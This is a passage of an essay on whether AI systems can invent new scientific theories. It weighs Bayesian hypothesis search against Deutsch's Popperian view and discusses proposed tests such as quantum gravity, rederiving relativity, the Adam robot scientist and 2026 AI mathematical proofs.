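Earlier models had trouble both finding theories and weighing them. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.7 settled on a false theory about a timer in one game. In another, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect that mattered but kept returning to ideas from Tetris and Pong. Tracking how well each theory fit the evidence would plausibly have helped GPT-5.5 more, because it had already found the right idea.

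### Whether the grammar sets the limit

Ullman and colleagues argue that a search of this kind produces new concepts. An ideal learner has every theory available from the start, so nothing is ever new to it. A learner who searches begins without the idea of a magnet and ends with it, and the idea changes what she expects. This is a good explanation of how a possible hypothesis becomes one the learner is considering. Combining old concepts can count as creation, since much human invention works that way.

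An obvious objection is that the search can only find theories its grammar can express. ZendoWorld tests this. The designers of the hand-made language deliberately left out "the same number of", then set the rule "the same number of blue pieces and red pieces". The program that won every other game lost this one every time, while seven of ten people solved it. Its language could express "more blue pieces than red". If the language had also contained the word "not", the program could have come very close to the rule with "not more blue than red and not more red than blue".

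A full programming language removes this sort of gap, but finding the right program in time is then difficult, as it is with Solomonoff's theory.

The most practical remedy is to let the system add to its own primitives. Suppose the number-game learner stores "even squares" as a fourth basic concept and divides the 0.9 equally among the four. The search will then propose "even squares" in about one round in four instead of one in 56. The learner can't express any new sets, but reaches complicated ones sooner. The learner should apply the change only to later games, because using the current draws to raise the prior would count them twice.

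*Siper ら* (Fukai, 2026), a Japanese digest of work by Matthew Siper, Ahmed Khalifa and Julian Togelius, describes an experiment with such a store of parts. A language model wrote and revised programs that generate levels for four video games, and the system saved pieces that successful programs shared. Over 160 runs, searches with a store always finished with higher scores than searches without one. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a learner could build up law templates in a similar way, by noticing a useful law in one subject and blanking out its particular concepts.

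A store of parts makes it easier to build concepts that a language can already express, but it wouldn't add "multiples of three" to the toy grammar. Language models are one source of new primitives. The ZendoWorld player that names its own concepts uses a language model to identify kinds of object, property and relation, then adds them to its formal language. When given written descriptions, this player found the "same number" rule in two of three attempts, probably because its designers had already included comparison words, not because of anything it added. Piriyakulkij and colleagues, whose method relies on a pretrained language model, acknowledge that it can't learn what that model doesn't already understand.

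Blank symbols don't depend on an existing vocabulary, but they are useful only when laws connect them to many observations. In the number game, a blank *f* could stand for any set, so it would help the learner no more than listing every subset did. With the ten metal objects, *f* and *g* require 20 yes-or-no decisions and account for 45 pairs. They also cover objects she hasn't tested. If a new object pulls on one that only magnets affect, it must be a magnet, and she can predict how it will behave with all the others.

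Even here, the designers had decided that a blank could stand for a kind of object but not for a quantity, so no search could have found a law in which the force weakens with distance. Ullman and colleagues expected that a language closer to mathematical equations would allow richer theories but be harder to search.

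## Judging whether a machine has created a new theory

The designers of the magnet learner knew from the start that it could never produce the idea of a force that weakens with distance. David Deutsch considers such knowledge enough to show that a program is not a general intelligence. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he writes that nobody should be able to know in advance "what ideas the program can never contemplate".

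### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch accepts Bayes's theorem but rejects "Bayesian epistemology", the view that knowledge consists of credences and grows when people become more confident in true theories. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he illustrates the theorem's use with someone who discovers that her milkman comes from the same small village as she does. She can use conditional probabilities to work out how surprising this is, and if she gets them wrong she may conclude that he is stalking her.

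Deutsch's own view, which he takes from Popper, is that theories have no probabilities and need no justification. Someone guesses a theory, called a *conjecture*, and people look for faults in it and drop it if they find a serious one. Observations can help to refute a conjecture, but nobody derives it from them. Deutsch also relies on the Popper–Miller argument, whose central claim is mistaken, but the rest of his case doesn't depend on that argument.

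Deutsch's main complaint about Bayesian updating is that it can't produce a new guess. Suppose someone watches a man cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To learn from him, she has to guess what he is trying to do. If "he is making a fire" is already among her guesses, Bayes's rule can raise its probability as she watches. But Deutsch points out that the rule can only adjust or, at best, choose among the guesses she already has.

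Deutsch's 2012 essay *Creative blocks* argues that nobody can specify the ability to create new theories the way programmers specify other software. A programmer might want a program that explains dark matter. If she lists the explanations she would accept, the program can't produce a new one, because she has already thought of everything on the list.

Deutsch also recalls seeing thousands of dates that began with 19, and not being surprised when dates beginning with 20 appeared. Simple extrapolation would have predicted another 19. This example is weaker because a Bayesian whose hypotheses include ordinary counting would also have expected the change.

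Deutsch thinks an AGI must choose its goals as well as its theories. A chess program searches for moves that lead to a fixed goal, and programmers have improved such programs by limiting which moves they consider. A general intelligence could decide to play for an interesting position instead of a win, or invent another game. It could create and criticise its goals like any other ideas.

In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch calls the Bayesian view "especially perverse" when applied to values, because it lets experience strengthen the values that experience rewards. This seems a fair criticism of an agent like AIXI, whose reward comes from outside, but less fair to Bayes's rule, which revises credences, not values. But if Deutsch is right that creativity requires choosing one's own goals, Scientist AI could not be creative, because its designers want it to explain the world without having goals.

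Deutsch nevertheless argued, in an abridged version of the essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He blamed bad philosophy and thought a single missing idea might be enough to put it right.

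### A hypothesis space that can change

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) makes Deutsch's demand technical by requiring that a general intelligence be able to change its own hypothesis space, for example by adding variables or proposing new mechanisms. Otherwise some of its errors are "unreachable", because no hypothesis it can form would correct them.

Thomas compares current language models to a pocket calculator. A calculator that works strictly from left to right gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 instead of the usual 14, and no amount of use will correct this. If its designers built in several rules for the order of operations, it could switch between them, but it couldn't adopt a rule they had left out. Similarly, a language model's architecture, vocabulary and maximum input length determine a family of possible text predictors. Training selects a member of the family, and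 extra computing time changes how the model uses that member, but only engineers can change the family.

This is accurate about the network, but it doesn't imply that the model has a fixed set of theories. The members of the family are ways of predicting text, and a text can define a new quantity in one sentence and state laws about it in the next. Similarly, a programming language has a fixed set of instructions, but people can use it to write new programs. Thomas also counts external memory as a change to the hypothesis space, and current AI agents can keep notes and code in files. A more convincing objection is that a model's weights usually stay the same while it works on a problem, so it may later lose a useful concept it invented unless something outside the network keeps a record.

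Thomas also argues that passive observation can't reveal causes without further assumptions. Suppose two lamps always go on and off together. Lamp A's light may trigger lamp B, B's light may trigger A, or a timer may control both. An onlooker can't tell which hypothesis is true just by watching. If she switches A off by hand and B goes out as well, she can rule out all but the first.

A Bayesian can make that inference as long as her hypotheses include what would happen if she intervened. Thomas is right that the onlooker's data don't contain this information. Someone has to conjecture it, and then she can apply Bayes's rule to the result of the experiment.

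### Testing a theory and inventing one

One reply to Deutsch is that a theory of how to test ideas need not explain where they come from, and Popper's own theory doesn't. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) notes that Popper left the question of how people form conjectures to psychologists, since the truth of a conjecture doesn't depend on its origin. For example, Anaxagoras proposed around 450 BC that the stars are distant suns, and he was right regardless of how he got the idea. If Popper can explain how to criticise that idea without explaining how Anaxagoras came up with it, a Bayesian can do the same.

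This seems a good defence of Bayes's rule as a standard for judging theories, though not as a complete design for AGI, because an AGI also needs a source of theories to judge. But Popperians have no design either, and Deutsch doesn't claim to have one.

Another reply starts from Deutsch's own view that all thinking is computation. He even calls the quest for understanding "a search problem, in an abstract space of ideas". So a program could in principle make conjectures, and researchers can study conjecture as a kind of search. In a discussion of *Creative blocks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Solomonoff induction already covers the infinite set of possible explanations. It does cover every computable explanation, but the learner still has to find the right one.

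The underlying disagreement is over whether the search for theories has a fixed target. A Bayesian search has one, because the product of prior and likelihood determines how good each theory is. Deutsch denies that the search for understanding has any predetermined objective. He does hold that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. His usual example is the seasons. A Greek myth explains winter by the grief of a goddess, but a different god with a different motive would have explained it equally well. The explanation by the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be altered in this way.

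Bayes's rule captures part of this. Suppose the myth could be adjusted equally easily to fit the same seasons in both hemispheres, opposite seasons, or no seasons in the south. It then gives opposite seasons a probability of 1/3, while the tilt theory gives them 1. Finding that Australia has summer during the European winter triples the odds in favour of the tilt theory over the myth. A fixed score can therefore favour a theory that is hard to vary, at least where the variations lead to different predictions.

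King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "Popper was wrong" to deny that evidence can make a theory more probable. Evidence often changes a reasonable person's confidence without proving or refuting anything. A failed prediction may come from a faulty instrument, a contaminated sample or a mistake in the analysis, so even a scientist who wants to refute a theory has to weigh these alternatives.

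King agrees with Popper that risky predictions are valuable, and thinks Bayes's rule explains why. If a theory gives a result a probability of 0.9 and its rivals give it only 0.03, finding that result multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 30. If the rivals give it 0.85, finding it multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Popper would count the first prediction as a severe test and the second as hardly a test.

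This is a strong answer to Popper on confirmation, but it doesn't address Deutsch's point about invention, and King doesn't claim that it does. Discussing early programs that tried to form concepts, King says nobody has yet worked out how a machine can transform its own language and invent concepts its designers did not specify. King and Deutsch disagree about what scientists should do with a theory once they have it, but both think nobody fully understands how to come up with one.

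In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that no process produces an accurate map of the world unless it has "Bayesian structure buried somewhere inside it", even if the process doesn't represent any probabilities. This claim makes the dispute hard to settle. If a machine created a great theory by guessing and criticising, Deutsch could cite it as proof that Popper was right, while Yudkowsky could say that its guesses reflected a good prior and its criticisms used strong evidence.

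A more informative experiment would keep the source of conjectures fixed and change only how the system chooses among them. One version could give every conjecture a probability, and the other could drop the ones that fail a test. If both found equally good theories after the same number of tests, the explicit probabilities would be adding little. This experiment would test the value of Bayesian scoring, but we would still need a way to recognise a new theory.

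### Quantum gravity as a test

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to Deutsch at an event in Berlin on September 24, 2025. TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* describes the event, where the host surprised Altman, who had named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book, by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*, Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 "figured out quantum gravity" and could explain how it had done so. A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, which physicists have not managed to do.

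Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, provided that the model could also explain why it had picked the problem. He cares more about that explanation than about the physics. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that nobody can test for AGI the way people test software. He argues that we know from people's stories that they are general intelligences, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

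The test is so demanding that passing it would be impressive, but failing it would show very little, since no human has passed it either. It is also flawed in practice, because if Altman asks GPT-8 to solve quantum gravity, the honest answer to "Why did you choose this problem?" is that Altman asked. And a model trained on scientists' letters and memoirs could write a moving account of its curiosity whether or not the account was true. The judges would need records of the work itself, including which ideas the model abandoned and why it abandoned them.

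Researchers might also struggle to tell whether the model had succeeded in creating a theory of quantum gravity. Physicists expect many effects of quantum gravity to appear only at energies far beyond those of any existing experiment, so researchers might have to judge between theories that make the same predictions for every feasible observation.

In late 2026, people were still naming quantum gravity as a target for AI. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, complains that every few months AI proves another theorem and someone announces that physics is next.

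### Repeating an old discovery

Another possible test is whether a machine can reproduce a known discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested giving an AI only the knowledge available in 1901 and seeing whether it arrives at special relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1905. 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), a Chinese article about the proposal, explains why this would be difficult. Newton's physics requires speeds to add, while Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light one fixed speed. Most physicists tried to resolve the conflict while still assuming that time is the same for everyone.

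The change Einstein made is easy to state in symbols. Suppose a spaceship moves away from the Earth at speed *v* and fires a probe forwards at speed *u*, as measured on the ship. The probe's speed *w* as measured from the Earth is

- **Newton:** w = u + v
- **Einstein:** w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where *c* is the speed of light. If both speeds are half the speed of light, Newton's formula gives *c* and Einstein's gives 0.8*c*. If the ship sends out a flash of light instead, *u* is *c*, and Einstein's formula gives *c* however fast the ship is moving. The conflict with Maxwell disappears, but only because the ship's clocks and the Earth's clocks no longer agree about time.

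Given suitable data, a program that searches over formulas could easily find Einstein's, but it would not necessarily have found his theory. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz worked out much of the same mathematics before Einstein, while keeping a universal time and the ether, an invisible medium supposed to carry light. In its mature form, Lorentz's theory predicts the same observations as special relativity, so only a learner's priors can favour one over the other.

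Anyone who ran Hassabis's test would have to judge more than the equations. A machine that reproduced Lorentz's theory would have done something remarkable, but it would not have taken the step that made Einstein's explanation new. The judges would need to see the machine question whether time is universal and use that idea to explain things it had not set out to explain.

虎嗅网's article predicts that an AI would fail because it would look for repairs within the old physics, couldn't identify which strange hypothesis deserved years of work, and wouldn't treat a clash between two successful theories as a problem. These predictions don't come from a trial, and a real trial would be hard to interpret. A model trained only on texts from before 1901 would have much less to learn from than current models do, so it might fail for lack of data. It might also succeed because of a hint, since an experimenter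 who knows the answer can easily give it away, for example by asking whether time has to be the same for everyone. Fixing the prompts in advance and testing the model on many discoveries would make the results easier to interpret.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a related argument about general relativity, which 冷眸 (2026) summarises and translates in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. Zahavy thinks that language models are good at induction and deduction but lack *abduction*, the leap to a new premise that would explain something puzzling. When Einstein began work on general relativity, Newton's theory had only tiny errors, which astronomers attributed to unknown planets. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to learn from. Einstein instead imagined someone in a closed lift, who can't tell whether gravity is pulling her down or the lift is accelerating upwards.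 Zahavy concludes that AI needs simulated physical worlds where it can try such experiments.

The historical part of this argument is persuasive. A learner who waits for a large prediction error may never question a theory as successful as Newton's. But a machine could also find a problem without a prediction error, by comparing theories on paper. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, which special relativity forbids. It is less clear that the machine needs a simulated world. Einstein only imagined the lift, and the example doesn't show that written physics alone would have been too little to imagine it from.

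### A robot that studied yeast

Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues built in the 2000s, made new discoveries about what the genes of baker's yeast do. According to King, Adam stored background biology and a set of competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, carried them out with laboratory robots, interpreted the results and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such a cycle.

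Adam is the closest of these examples to an explicit Bayesian learner, and its results are about nature, not mathematics. But its designers had written the language in which it described genes and their functions, and King says its main limitation is the narrowness of that domain. Adam discovered new facts of a familiar type but had no way to determine that biology needed a concept its language lacked.

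An older program called BACON shows how hard it can be to say where discovery begins. Given numerical data, BACON looked for combinations of quantities that stay constant, and it rediscovered one of Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If a planet's distance from the sun is measured in multiples of the Earth's distance and its year in Earth years, the cube of the distance is nearly equal to the square of the year. For Mars, the distance is 1.524 and the year is 1.881, so the cube is 3.540 and the square is 3.538. For Jupiter, the cube is 140.9 and the square is 140.7.

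King considers this a real account of part of scientific discovery. The sociologist Harry Collins disagrees. In his September 2026 essay *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he points out that BACON received data that already fitted Kepler's laws. Kepler first had to separate the data from the noise. He also worked with distances from the sun, which an astronomer who placed the Earth at the centre would have had no reason to use. Both are right about BACON, because it carried out one step of Kepler's work after people had done the earlier steps.

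### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems proved several major conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many unknowns, all whole numbers from 0 to *k* − 1. Each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns, such as *x* − *y* = 3, with counting that wraps around from *k* − 1 to 0. If all the equations can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve, because choosing a value for *x* determines every unknown linked to it, and there are only *k* values to try.

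According to the conjecture, this changes when a few of the equations are faulty. No efficient method can then reliably distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the equations can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can, unless P equals NP, which almost no specialist expects. A proof has to show how to turn problems already known to be hard into such puzzles. Specialists described the construction the AI's proof uses to do this as new.

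It helps to separate three achievements that people tend to run together when they ask whether a machine has created something.

| Achievement | What people supply | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated conjecture | The question and the accepted axioms | Check each step of the proof |
| Building a new concept on the way | The question and the axioms, but not the concept | Compare it with earlier work and see whether others find it useful |
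| Proposing a new explanation of nature | Observations and existing theories | Criticise it and test its predictions |

Proving a stated conjecture is like chess in that the goal is fixed and the rules determine whether a proof reaches it. Deutsch could reasonably say that this is not the creativity he means. But Khot's conjecture doesn't mention the construction that proved it, so the system had to produce an idea that nobody had put in its instructions.

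This also weakens Deutsch's argument about dark matter. He was right that a programmer can't obtain a new explanation by listing the acceptable ones, but she doesn't need a list if she can test whether the program has succeeded. Mathematicians could say precisely what would count as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without having one. No test that precise exists for explanations of nature. A program can check whether a theory of dark matter fits the observations, but many bad theories will fit them too.

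Thomas's definitions give a similar result. Thomas calls a conjecture "synthetic" if neither the observations nor an already accepted framework implies it. A theorem follows from the axioms, so it cannot be synthetic, however surprising it is. The decision to introduce a new operation or concept can be synthetic, because the axioms don't require anyone to define it. Introducing a new operation or concept is therefore better evidence of creativity than proving a theorem.

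Whether a concept is new also depends on its history. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth outside force can lead to infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but it is evidence that a machine created the central idea only if the idea didn't come from a person.

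Expert opinion is an imperfect guide to novelty too. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A panel of experts might therefore reject a theory because it is new. Automated ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

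The survey also found that models without written reasoning produced a narrow range of ideas. Reasoning models explored more widely, but none spontaneously proposed a *null hypothesis*, which says that an expected effect doesn't exist. Scientists proposed null hypotheses more freely. This gap is notable because major theories have sometimes begun when someone denied what everyone else assumed. However, an instruction to question each assumption might change what the models propose.

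### Whether science needs a shared new language

Collins thinks success in mathematics won't carry over to frontier science, because computers do well in closed domains, where people have settled what the objects are and what counts as a result. His examples are chess, mathematical problems and much of molecular biology, such as predicting how proteins fold. In open domains, scientists still have to decide what to look for and which measurements to believe, and they develop new language together as they do so.

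Collins argues that a language belongs to the group that speaks it, and that no single speaker controls how it changes. People absorb a group's knowledge by living and working in it, whereas language models imitate its members by analysing the text it has produced. Collins thinks that they do this extraordinarily well, but that imitation isn't enough at the frontier, where the group hasn't yet worked out its new terms. His answer to whether AI can reproduce human intelligence is "Not yet," which leaves open the possibility that it eventually will.

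The distinction between open and closed domains seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat the Unique Games proof as a sign that new physics is near. The claim about community is less of a barrier, because one person can coin a term, as Nelson Goodman coined "grue", even though a group must adopt it. A machine could propose a term and leave scientists to decide whether it was useful. The harder problem is the practical knowledge that scientists use to judge a measurement, much of which they never write down. A system that only reads papers will miss this knowledge, though a system might learn it by working in a laboratory every day.

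So far, machines have made discoveries about nature in a language that people supplied, as Adam did, and have produced an apparently new construction in a domain where people had fixed the rules. A new explanation of nature built on a new concept would be a further step. King, who is optimistic about the field, wrote in August 2026 that current systems rarely rebuild their conceptual foundations or decide for themselves which problems matter.

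Deutsch still criticises current methods. In July 2026 he led a discussion on the limitations of language models, according to the programme of Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, a series of expert discussions. The proofs are evidence against the strongest form of his pessimism, the view that the field has made no progress towards creativity, because its programs produce constructions that specialists haven't seen before.

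They are much weaker evidence about Bayesianism. Nobody built these systems to list hypotheses and update an explicit probability for each, and whether their networks approximate Bayes internally is a separate question. A system with a proof checker can propose an idea, find the flaw in it and try another without assigning a probability to anything. This resembles the conjecture and criticism that Deutsch recommends, but the systems do it after training on testable objectives, a technique he said AGI researchers would have to drop.
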